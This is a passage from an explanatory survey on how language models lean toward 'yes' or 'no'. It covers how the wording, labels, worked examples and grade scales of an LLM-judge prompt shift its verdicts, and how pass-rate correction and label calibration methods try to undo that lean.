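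Steering also changed the model's stated reasons. To defend the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". Asking a model to reason before answering may therefore not remove an existing lean, although steering can push a model harder than its own lean would.

Steering also doesn't show that this direction is what changes when an evaluator rewords a question. Activation patching tests that more directly. The researcher runs the original question and saves the model's internal activity, then runs the reworded question with one piece of that activity replaced by the saved version. If the original answer returns, that piece is enough to carry the effect of the wording. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) applies this method to reworded opinion statements, replacing activity only at the last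 token before the answer. Patching there can locate the effect just before the model responds, but not the earlier point in the prompt where it arose.

### What does a correctness probe detect?

In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the shared direction matched the model's own answers better than it matched the truth. True/false probes, which researchers train to detect whether a statement or answer is correct, could have the same problem. Models usually accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, so these probes may instead detect whether the model would say yes.

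*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tests whether a probe tracks an answer's correctness or the model's own verdict on it by comparing correct answers that the model rejects with wrong answers that it accepts. A probe that tracks correctness should score the correct answers higher, while one that tracks the verdict should score the wrong ones higher.

Lu had four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, answer mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a character. Each model answered every question eight times. When a question had both correct and wrong answers, he picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, "Yes or No". He kept a pair only if the model gave at least 70% probability to one verdict in both cases. He measured the model's internal activity at the last token of the original answer,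 before the request for a verdict.

The simplest probe used the difference between the average activity for correct and wrong answers, and no information about the model's verdicts. Lu built it on one subject and tested it on the other. When a wrong answer the model had accepted was paired with a correct answer it had rejected, the probe ranked the wrong one higher 57% to 87% of the time, above the 50% expected by chance in all eight combinations of model and subject.

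He then calculated two separate directions from the average activity for each kind of answer:

verdict direction = ½ [(correct, accepted − correct, rejected) + (wrong, accepted − wrong, rejected)]

correctness direction = ½ [(correct, accepted − wrong, accepted) + (correct, rejected − wrong, rejected)]

When Lu applied these directions to the other subject, the verdict direction ranked accepted answers above rejected ones in 57% to 93% of the conflicting pairs. The correctness direction ranked correct answers above wrong ones in only 17% to 44%, so it mostly followed the model's verdict too. The activity may still hold some information about correctness. In an analysis of all four kinds of answer, scores along the correctness direction rose with correctness, though they rose more with the model's verdict.

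Lu checked whether the model was just accepting answers it found probable. After he adjusted for each answer's probability and length, the verdict direction was still ahead in all eight comparisons. He also applied the directions, without refitting them, to two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA. After he adjusted for the answer letter and its probability, the verdict direction remained ahead in 15 of 16 comparisons, and in the other the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

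The verdicts came from a yes/no question, so they could include a lean. Half the answers in the main test were correct by design, yet by Lu's counts Qwen2.5-7B accepted 84% of its mathematics answers and Qwen2.5-14B only 28%. He therefore asked for the verdicts on the two benchmarks again, first with X for correct and Y for incorrect, then with the letters swapped. He averaged the log-odds of "correct" over the two versions to cancel any preference for a letter.

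When both versions gave a confident verdict, they agreed on at least 92.7% of the answers. The verdict direction was ahead of the correctness direction in all 16 comparisons, clearly in 12. In the other four, the models rejected too few correct answers for a precise estimate. A preference for the word "Yes" therefore can't explain what the probe detects. A general tendency to affirm still could, because the prompt always asked whether the answer was correct, never whether it was wrong.

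Changing the labels affected how readily models accepted an answer. On MMLU, OLMo 3 7B accepted 128 wrong answers and rejected 70 correct ones when it answered yes or no. With X and Y, it accepted 857 wrong answers and rejected four correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B moved the other way, going from accepting 189 wrong answers and rejecting 112 correct ones to accepting 32 and rejecting 260. Part of this comes from the 70% threshold, which kept different answers with each pair of labels. But the internal signal still predicted the verdicts, so the labels may have changed the point at which a model accepts an answer more than how it ranks the answers.

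Lu did not alter the activity along these directions, so his study shows what the probes are associated with, not what causes the verdict. A developer who uses such a probe to catch a model's mistakes should test it on answers that the model wrongly accepts, because the probe is most likely to miss those mistakes.

### Is the lean there before sampling?

Huang needed token probabilities to separate the width s of his fitted curve from the sampling temperature T, which he did in two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. If θ is again the model's rating, m the shift caused by the answer format and ℓ the log-odds of endorsement before sampling, then

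ℓ = (θ ± m)/s

P(endorse) = σ(ℓ/T)

An evaluator who has only sampled answers can estimate the product of s and T but can't tell a hesitant model from a noisy sampler. Token probabilities provide ℓ, which lets the evaluator estimate T separately.

The estimated T was close to its actual setting, so the hesitation and the shift m must already be in the probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero therefore wouldn't remove the lean, and even a slight lean could then determine every close case.

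Sampling noise doesn't explain Qwen's inconsistent ratings either. When Huang repeated wordings with only incidental changes, 69% of them gave exactly the same result, but different wordings of the same question gave quite different ratings. Both models also tended to affirm (+0.26 in Nemotron with the letters A and B, +0.29 in Qwen with Chinese labels). Huang analyzed only the output probabilities, but researchers could trace this tendency inside both models, which they can't do with closed models such as GPT-5.6-Luna.

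### Where the lean could come from

A model may lean toward a word partly because that word appeared more often in its training data. But the lean reverses between datasets in Bhatt and Ivanova's first study, so something other than a fixed preference learned from word frequency must account for the reversals. Word frequency also doesn't easily explain why some models tend to affirm when they answer with letters.

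The mix of answers in the training data could produce a different lean for each kind of question. For example, a model that mostly saw "No" after questions about rumours might learn to deny rumours in general. This explanation fits the reversals, but it would fit almost any pattern of results. The retraining by Yu and colleagues is stronger evidence, although they intended it as a remedy. Training a few heads on only "Yes" examples made Llama 3 lean heavily towards yes in mathematics. This shows that a skewed mix can create a lean, but not that one created the original lean towards "no".

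The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. Tuned models leaned less than base models on Bhatt and Ivanova's factual questions but more in Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas. Instruction tuning can't be the source of every format bias, because the base version of OLMo 2 in Laubrock's study was already highly sensitive to the order of the options.

Preference training rewards replies that people or other models rate highly. It could teach a model to be cautious, and therefore to answer "no", if raters mark down bad advice more than excessive caution. Cheung and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this, but chatbots have often been through both instruction tuning and preference training, so comparing a chatbot with its base model can't show which one produced the lean. To find out, researchers would need to give the same balanced questions to versions of one model saved after each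 stage.

The same comparison would help explain the shared direction for judgments. Lu and colleagues suggest that this direction emerges during pretraining, from text that often links truth, approval and agreement, and that later training refines it. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so this remains a conjecture.

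## How do labels and formats change an LLM judge's verdicts?

Developers who use a model as a judge rarely examine its internals, but they do write its prompt, which contains many labels. For example, an accept/reject judge for a support chatbot reads the customer's question, the chatbot's reply, a rule such as "The reply must answer the question" and perhaps a few worked examples with their verdicts. It then answers Yes or No, and the chatbot's score is the share of Yes answers.

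Labels can affect this score in several places. The developer can ask whether a reply is acceptable or whether it is unacceptable. The verdict words might be "Yes" and "No", "pass" and "fail", or 1 and 0. Most of the worked examples may have the verdict "Yes". If the judge gives grades instead, the names of the grades and the order in which they are listed can also affect the score.

Judges also react to irrelevant features of the reply. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish an answer's quality from features such as length, tone and formatting, and both of these from the context in which the judge reads it. They also distinguish bias from plain error, such as when a judge accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it misses the mistake. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges that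 return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut a typical judge's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Changing the verdict words wouldn't fix this style bias, but a label effect is easier to isolate because the developer can submit the same reply twice and change only the labels.

### Asking whether an answer is wrong

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, varied the question wording and answer labels for small open models that judged whether proposed answers were correct. They measured how often a model scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.67 when the question asked whether the answer was incorrect, 0.62 when "No" meant correct, 0.59 when "False" meant correct, and 0.77 when 0 meant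 correct and 1 meant incorrect. On average, these changes lowered the score by 0.13.

The drop probably occurred because the models misapplied the instruction for some answers. A constant bias towards one word can't explain it, because that would shift every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. After the researchers removed the part of the models' internal activity that varied with the instruction, the remaining activity still separated correct from wrong answers well (0.79 on average).

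Many developers give LLM judges rules that contain negations. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 rules for counselling dialogues in both an affirmative and a negated form with the same meaning. Six low-cost judges changed their verdict between the two forms in 14.1% of cases when the rules were in Korean and 12.1% when they were in English. They also wrote each rule in a second pair of equivalent forms, one with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") and one with an exception. Across both kinds of pair, the rate on short constructed dialogues with Korean rules ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. Some of these changes are noise, since the judges also varied a little when given the same request again.

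In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to apply the rule that "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing". It correctly wrote that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, but then returned the verdict "violated". A developer who checked only the judge's reasoning would have missed the error.

Han and Kim had no human verdicts, so they can show that at least one verdict in such a pair is wrong, but not which. Claude drafted all the rules and constructed dialogues, which may have helped the Claude judges. Han and Kim also describe a study by Bagaria and colleagues (2026), who reversed the meaning of rules and found that the judge often kept its verdict. The judge in that study also gave negative verdicts more often when a rule contained negation words.

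### Worked examples that mostly say yes

Developers often choose good answers as worked examples for an LLM judge, so the verdicts in its prompt may be mostly Yes. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether this matters in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*. They had Llama-3.1-8B compare a video model's answers with reference answers, and changed the four worked examples in the judge's prompt while keeping the same 200 answers from each of two datasets. Two people judged the same answers, and another model settled their disagreements.

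When given three Yes examples and one No, the judge accepted 86.0% of the answers on the NExT-QA dataset, where people accepted 56.5%. On MSVD-QA it accepted 83.0%, compared with 63.5% for people. With one Yes and three No examples, its acceptance rate stayed within two points of the human rate on both datasets.

The published error counts also show how the judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones changed. People accepted 113 of the NExT-QA answers and rejected 87. With mostly Yes examples, the judge wrongly rejected 7 of the 113 and wrongly accepted 66 of the 87. Its hit rate was therefore 106/113, or 94%, and its false-alarm rate was 66/87, or 76%. The last four columns of the table come from the same calculation for each set of examples.

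| Dataset | Examples | Judge accepts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 73% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| NExT-QA | 2 Yes, 2 No (set A) | 55.5% | 63% | 46% | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| NExT-QA | 2 Yes, 2 No (set B) | 55.0% | 68% | 38% | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| NExT-QA | 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 94% | 76% | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 Yes, 3 No | 64.0% | 76% | 42% | 0.34 | 0.91 |
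| MSVD-QA | 2 Yes, 2 No (set A) | 61.5% | 69% | 48% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 Yes, 2 No (set B) | 66.0% | 79% | 44% | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 Yes, 1 No | 83.0% | 90% | 71% | 0.19 | 0.71 |

On NExT-QA, the mostly-Yes examples made the judge far more lenient than balanced set A did, but the difference between its hit and false-alarm rates was almost the same (0.18 against 0.17). That difference was a third to a half smaller than with the other two sets, though it shrinks for any judge that accepts nearly everything, because both rates approach 100%. The sensitivity d′ allows for this, and on both datasets its value for the mostly-Yes examples lies within the range of the other three sets. The examples clearly moved the judge's threshold for accepting an answer, but there is no clear sign that they changed its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. With 200 answers per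 dataset, a moderate change could have gone undetected.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that mostly-No examples did not make the judge stricter because it already tends to accept answers, so the No examples must first offset that tendency. Their data don't support this well, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases. The judge might instead infer from the examples how many answers are acceptable, much as Laubrock's models responded to stated base rates, but then mostly-No examples should have lowered acceptance.

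There was only one mostly-Yes set, so it may also have been unusual in some other way. It contained two questions about the timing of events and one about causes, whereas the other sets in the table contained one about timing and two about causes. The researchers reply that measured accuracy differs by only about nine points between question types. But that figure describes the questions being judged, so it is little evidence of what happens when the types of the worked examples change.

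In a further test with a single example, the effect was in the same direction as in the main result. Scores were 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA when the example's verdict was Yes. But the video model also saw the example in those runs, so its answers may have changed. Changing the example also moved the NExT-QA score by up to 18 points.

The judge was small and not very good. Its agreement with people (Cohen's κ) was between 0.17 and 0.36, while the two people agreed with each other at about 0.69. A stronger judge's verdicts might shift less, because fewer answers would lie close to its threshold. Balancing the examples is sensible anyway because it takes almost no effort, but it wouldn't have made this judge reliable.

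### Judges that seldom reject

Some judges accept too much even when the prompt isn't obviously skewed. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (*Beyond Consensus*, October 2025) had 14 models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of those models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, and every judge missed more than a quarter of the invalid items. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias.

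Accuracy shows little about how well a judge catches invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of invalid items, the most of any judge, but it accepted only 83.8% of valid ones, so its accuracy was about 82%. A developer who chose the most accurate judge would therefore pass over the one best at catching invalid feedback.

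A judge that accepts most invalid outputs overestimates weak models more than strong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones. If 92.5% of a model's outputs are valid, the judge accepts 94% of them all, which is close to the true rate. If only 60% are valid, it still accepts 88%. The real gap between the two models is 32.5 points, but the gap in the judge's acceptance rates is only about seven.

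It is unclear how much of this comes from labels. The judges always had to choose "valid" or "invalid", and the researchers didn't reverse the question or use neutral labels. The prompt also contained a worked example, and the part printed in the paper has the verdict "valid". In light of Ahmad and colleagues' result, that example might have made the judges more lenient. Many of the errors may also be ordinary failures to notice a mistake in the feedback, which Zhou and colleagues wouldn't count as bias.

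Combining the judges helped a little. Rejecting an item whenever at least four of the 14 judges rejected it caught 30.9% of invalid items, compared with 19.2% under majority vote. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that estimates each judge's error rates from human labels. With labels for five of the six feedback-writing models, it predicted the share of valid feedback from the sixth to within 1.2 percentage points on average. The six shares were similar, so guessing the average of the other five, without any judge, would have been off by only about 2.3 points.

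Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of Korean legal questions, the judge tended to reject answers, with a false-negative rate of 10.8%. It treated short official answers as complete and marked down responses that gave more detail. These reference answers seem to have caused much of the strictness, but a developer could mistake it for a preference for the word "incorrect".

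### The names and order of grades

When a judge gives a grade from 1 to 5, the numbers are labels for descriptions such as "excellent". Li, Dou and colleagues changed the order or form of these labels for five judges, keeping the answers and descriptions the same, in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Listing the grades from 5 down to 1, or in random order, changed 19% to 28% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the benchmark. Replacing the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals changed 16% to 23%. The other judges were mostly less stable, and Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores on one benchmark.

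Most of GPT-4o's grade changes were small, typically one point. Its correlation with human scores on one benchmark was 0.57 with the usual numbers and between 0.56 and 0.59 with the new labels. The new labels therefore changed many individual grades without making the judge much better or worse at ranking answers. These changes may hardly matter for a leaderboard, but they do matter if an answer needs a 4 to pass.

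Li and colleagues didn't send the same prompt twice, so some of the changes could be noise, even at temperature zero. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did repeat prompts in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, where they tested a more drastic change by making 1 the best score and 5 the worst. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks and converted the reversed scores back to the usual scale. In 34 of the 35 combinations, reversing the scale changed more scores than repeating the prompt did.

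Accounting for how often a judge repeats its own scores changes how judges compare. On a benchmark of summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score under the original and reversed scales 80.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9% of the time. But when the scale stayed the same, Gemma repeated its scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by 17 points for Gemma and only four for GPT-5.4.

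Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each answer on both scales and averaging the results, which reduces dependence on either direction. But if a judge ignores the new instruction and gives an answer 4 on both scales, the second 4 converts to 2 and the average is 3. An answer that gets 5 both times also averages 3, so averaging would erase every difference between the answers. Developers should look at the two sets of scores separately before combining them.

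A grading scale resembles a multiple-choice question, and the position of a score in the list also affects a judge's verdict. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) put each score in each position equally often to separate the effect of its value from the effect of its position. Position biases differed across the six judges, and the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

### Two verdicts or several grades?

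There is little evidence on whether asking only for accept or reject avoids some of these problems. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) let judges grade an AI agent's use of tools as 0, 0.5 or 1, then converted the middle grade to leave two verdicts. The rankings of the judges before and after the conversion had a correlation of just 0.03. However, the conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, so judges that hedged gained the most. The result shows that how evaluators treat middle grades can change the rankings, but it doesn't show what the judges would have answered if they had been given only two options. Those answers could differ from the converted grades, just as binary answers differed from ratings in Lu and colleagues' comparison.

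*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that models agreed with people most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10, so more grades aren't necessarily better. Grades do have a practical advantage when a judge decides which outputs reach users, because the developer can use human-labelled examples to choose the pass mark instead of leaving the judge to interpret "acceptable".

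### Correcting the pass rate

If a developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can correct the total. Let θ be the true share of acceptable outputs, H the judge's hit rate, F its false-alarm rate and p the share it accepts. The judge accepts some good outputs and some bad ones:

p = θH + (1 − θ)F

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − F) / (H − F)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and derived a confidence interval. The formula corrects only the overall rate and doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. Adjusting the probabilities of "yes" and "no" can change individual verdicts.

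For the mostly-Yes judge on NExT-QA, the formula gives (0.860 − 0.759)/(0.938 − 0.759), or 56.5%. This matches the human figure exactly, but only because H and F come from the same 200 answers. If the judge accepted 87% of a new batch instead of 86%, the corrected figure would rise by 5.6 points to 62.1%, because the formula divides the one-point increase by 0.179.

A lean makes this worse even if it does not change discrimination. A judge with the same d′ of 0.84 but no lean would have a denominator of about 0.33, so a one-point error would become three points.

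Errors in H and F matter too, and human labels are expensive. With 113 good and 87 bad labelled answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the mostly-Yes judge's corrected rate a margin of about ±26 points, even with unlimited new outputs to judge. The 200 human labels alone would give about ±7 points. In the best case, when half the outputs are acceptable and the judge is equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable ones, a judge needs a hit rate above 85% and a false-alarm rate below 15% to give a smaller margin than the human labels alone.

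None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, met the standard, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot replies, GPT-4.1-mini already met it. The correction reduced the average error on Chatbot Arena for all six models whose win rates they estimated, but the intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide.

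The correction also assumes that the judge's hit and false-alarm rates are the same for the labelled outputs and the new ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly when developers compare two models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. The difference between its hit and false-alarm rates was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

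The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts on both models with the same error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. This correction made a wrong result more extreme, and the interval made it look certain. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

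A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human-labelled pass rate and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts differ between the labelled and unlabelled outputs:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on new outputs − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge adds little noise and the estimate relies more on the human labels. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. PPI++ needs labelled outputs from each model being compared. Lee and colleagues point out that the basic version of this method can be biased when the share of acceptable outputs differs between the labelled and new sets.

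### How to test a judge

A developer can check a judge for these problems before trusting its scores:

1. Collect outputs from every model the judge will assess, and have at least two people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. Include enough bad outputs. In Jain and colleagues' data, a random sample of 200 would contain only about 15, too few to measure a false-alarm rate.

2. Find out how well people agree. Where they disagree, the judge can't be expected to match a single correct verdict. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, group outputs by how much people agree and compare the judge with a held-out person in each group.

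3. Send the original prompt twice, as Lukassen and colleagues do. The share of verdicts that change is the baseline for every later comparison.

4. Change one feature at a time. Ask whether the output is unacceptable, swap the meanings of neutral verdict letters, and reverse the order of the verdicts or grades. Try several sets of worked examples, with equal numbers of accepts and rejects in random order. Rephrase the instructions too, since *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two similar prompts gave different majority verdicts on some of only ten questions.

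5. Convert every answer back to accept or reject, and check a sample by hand. If the opening word is ambiguous, have a second model transcribe the decision from the full reply.

6. Calculate the hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′ for each version and each assessed model. If only the threshold moves, averaging over balanced versions or choosing a new pass mark may be enough. If d′ collapses under one version, the judge is probably misreading the instruction, and averaging would mix those errors into the result.

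7. Choose the final prompt, then measure its error rates again on labelled outputs that played no part in the choice. Error rates from one prompt don't carry over to another, as the mostly-Yes examples show.

8. Correct the pass rate only if the hit rate is well above the false-alarm rate, and use separate error rates for each model unless there is good evidence that they match. Report the interval along with the corrected figure. If it is wider than the interval from the human labels alone, use the human labels.

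## Can the lean be subtracted afterwards?

Label calibration changes individual answers, unlike correcting a judge's pass rate. The evaluator estimates how strongly a model prefers each answer token, subtracts that preference from the token's log probability, and reads the answer again. This can work well when the evaluator can see the token probabilities and knows the correct answers to some of the questions. In a moral or political survey, it can remove the model's actual view along with the lean.

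*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) uses "calibration" to mean something closer to setting a scale to zero before weighing. This can be confusing, because the word usually means that a forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time.

### Three estimates of the same lean

Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 two film reviews labelled "Negative" and "Positive", then asked it to label the text "N/A". A model without a lean would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Contextual calibration treats this as the lean and divides it out:

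corrected score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | empty input)

The method averages the model's preference over three contentless inputs: "N/A", a placeholder for a hidden word, and no text at all. It assumes that the model shows the same preference on these inputs as on a real question.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found cases where it doesn't. One task asks whether a sentence answers a question. If both slots contain "N/A", the two texts match, and the model takes the match as a sign that the answer is yes. On this task, contextual calibration cut the accuracy of the smaller of their two main PaLM 2 models from 81.2% to 56.9%. They proposed averaging over a batch of real questions instead:

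corrected score(y) = log P(y | question) − average log P(y) over the batch

About ten questions were enough for a good estimate, and the method doesn't require knowing their correct answers. But it treats any difference between the averages as a lean, which is accurate only if the correct answers in the batch are about evenly split.

RBCorr, the correction that Bhatt and Ivanova tested in their second study, makes the same subtraction but takes the averages from a separate calibration set. Each answer option is correct equally often in that set, so the evaluator needs to know the correct answers to build it.

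Take an invented question to which a model gives "yes" a log probability of −1.5 and "no" one of −0.5. The reference values in the table are also invented. (Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms, so contextual calibration fits the same layout.)

| Method | Reference for "yes" | Reference for "no" | "Yes" corrected | "No" corrected | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | No |
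| Contextual calibration | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.1 | No |
| Batch calibration | −2.1 | −0.7 | +0.6 | +0.2 | Yes |
| RBCorr | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.4 | No |

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, point out that all such methods answer "yes" if log P(yes) − log P(no) exceeds a reference point, and differ only in where they put that point. Without correction, it is 0. Here it is −0.6, −1.4 or −0.5, depending on the method. The question scores −1.0, so the answer is "yes" only with the reference point at −1.4.

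Calibration therefore moves the criterion and leaves d′ alone. It can't help a judge that misreads "unacceptable" as "acceptable".

### How much accuracy comes back

Contextual calibration raised GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 points. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 labelled far too many reviews positive at the usual 50% cut-off, but a 68% cut-off would have given 94% accuracy. Batch calibration raised average accuracy across 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% for the smaller PaLM 2 model and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger one.

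These models are long out of date. Bhatt and Ivanova tested RBCorr on their 12 somewhat newer open models and ten datasets: the four yes/no sets described earlier, two with three answer options and four with four. Using more than about 100 questions for calibration brought little further gain. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on five of the datasets.

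| Dataset | Options | Accuracy before | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (reading comprehension) | 2 | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3 | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MMLU, humanities | 4 | 52.5% | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| MMLU, social science | 4 | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

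On bAbI, where the base model had said "no" to almost everything, RBCorr raised its accuracy to 87.9%. The instruction-tuned version scored 86.6% before correction and 88.7% after it, so the gap between the two versions shrank from 27.6 points to 0.8. Nearly all of the improvement in reading comprehension that the raw scores suggested came from the instruction-tuned version's more even use of "yes" and "no".

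The four-option sets had much less bias to remove. For questions with more than two options, Bhatt and Ivanova measure bias as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the totals in the answer key. In social science, this was only 0.04 before calibration. Contextual calibration raised it to 0.39, so the model must have had a lean with the empty input that it didn't have with real questions.

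A correction that reduces bias more can improve accuracy less. On SNLI, contextual calibration gained the most accuracy but only reduced the bias from 0.33 to 0.30, while RBCorr reduced it to 0.11 and gained half as much accuracy.

The comparison is weak evidence on whether RBCorr's balanced calibration set is worth the effort, because all ten datasets had equal numbers of each correct answer and an ordinary batch was therefore already close to balanced. RBCorr also uses the known answers only to balance the set. An evaluator with labelled questions could instead search directly for the cut-off that makes the fewest errors. Zhou and colleagues tried something similar, using labelled examples to choose how much of the batch average to subtract, and gained only one more point on average.

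### Reusing a correction

Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a model's lean can be estimated once and subtracted everywhere. They applied each correction to another dataset of the same question type, another model in the same family, or another prompt format. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction achieved by a correction estimated on the target itself.

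| What changed | Transfers tested | Successful | Average change in accuracy, all transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 22% | +1.3 points |
| Model | 1,008 | 10% | −0.1 points |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10% | 0.0 points |

The success rates make transferred corrections look somewhat worse than they are, because they include the four-option sets, where even the target's own correction often gained nothing. But the averages are also close to zero, and moving a correction between models or prompts slightly increased the bias overall. This fits the earlier finding that the same models lean differently on different datasets.

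If corrections seldom transfer between two sets of factual yes/no questions, there is also little reason to trust a correction for moral surveys that subtracts a model's lean as measured on factual questions with known answers.

### Balanced and still wrong

In 2024, correction often left a good deal of bias behind. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families on 279 tasks and used two measures. The first is the relative standard deviation of accuracy across the correct answers:

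RSD = standard deviation of the accuracies for each correct answer / overall accuracy

If half the correct answers are yes and half no, this equals Bhatt and Ivanova's measure divided by accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on bAbI, the value is 0.41/0.59, or about 0.69. Values of 0.6 or more were normal in Reif and Schwartz's study when the prompt had at most two worked examples.

The second measure compares the model's average probabilities with an even split. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 55% on every question looks nearly unbiased on this measure, although it always answers yes. The two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. Instruction tuning made accuracy more even across the answers but often pushed the average probabilities further apart.

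Contextual calibration made both measures worse for instruction-tuned models. Reif and Schwartz suspected this was because such models rarely see inputs like "N/A" in training. Their own method hides each worked example in turn, asks the model to label it, and averages the results separately for each correct answer. With 8 or 16 examples in the prompt, it worked better than the older methods, but accuracy still differed considerably between answers.

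Guo and Yuan show more directly that restoring balance does not always restore accuracy. They gave five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters worked examples labelled with pairs of words, some of them unrelated to the task, such as "wet" and "dry" for film reviews. In 45 of 86 conditions, a model's token scores favoured the same word for at least 80% of the texts. Batch calibration brought all 45 back towards an even split but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the scores contained no usable information about the text, so the correction replaced a constant answer with guesses. Contextual calibration restored balance in 16 of the 45.

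Equal averages don't guarantee an even split of answers either. Suppose 90 questions score −1, which means "no", and 10 score +9, which means "yes". The average is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing, and 90% of the answers are still "no". Skewed scores like these may explain a poor result in *TriCalRAG* (2026), a test of whether models can spot anomalies in computer logs. Half of the log excerpts were anomalous, but in 11 of 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the model's token scores marked fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the excerpts as anomalous. The number was 10 after contextual calibration and 12 after batch calibration.

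Adding labelled examples to the prompt worked better than subtracting the lean afterwards. When the prompt included the three most similar past incidents with their correct labels, none of the eight combinations had an extreme split. Applying contextual calibration to these results then produced an extreme split in two of the eight.

### When the true answers are mostly no

In a hypothetical batch of 100 questions, the correct answer to 80 is "no". Each question's score is log P(yes) − log P(no), and the model leans slightly towards "no".

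| Group | Questions | Raw score | After RBCorr (+0.5) | After batch calibration (+1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer yes, clear | 10 | +2.25 | +2.75 | +3.65 |
| Correct answer yes, close | 10 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +1.15 |
| Correct answer no, close | 40 | −1.00 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Correct answer no, clear | 40 | −3.00 | −2.50 | −1.60 |
| Answers that are correct | | 90 | 100 | 60 |

The average score is +1 for questions whose answer is yes and −2 for those whose answer is no. RBCorr gives the two groups equal weight, so its reference point is halfway between them, at −0.5. Subtracting it corrects the model's wrong answers to ten close questions. Batch calibration instead subtracts the average of all 100 scores, −1.4, which is lower mainly because most of the questions have the answer no. This turns 40 correct noes into wrong yeses.

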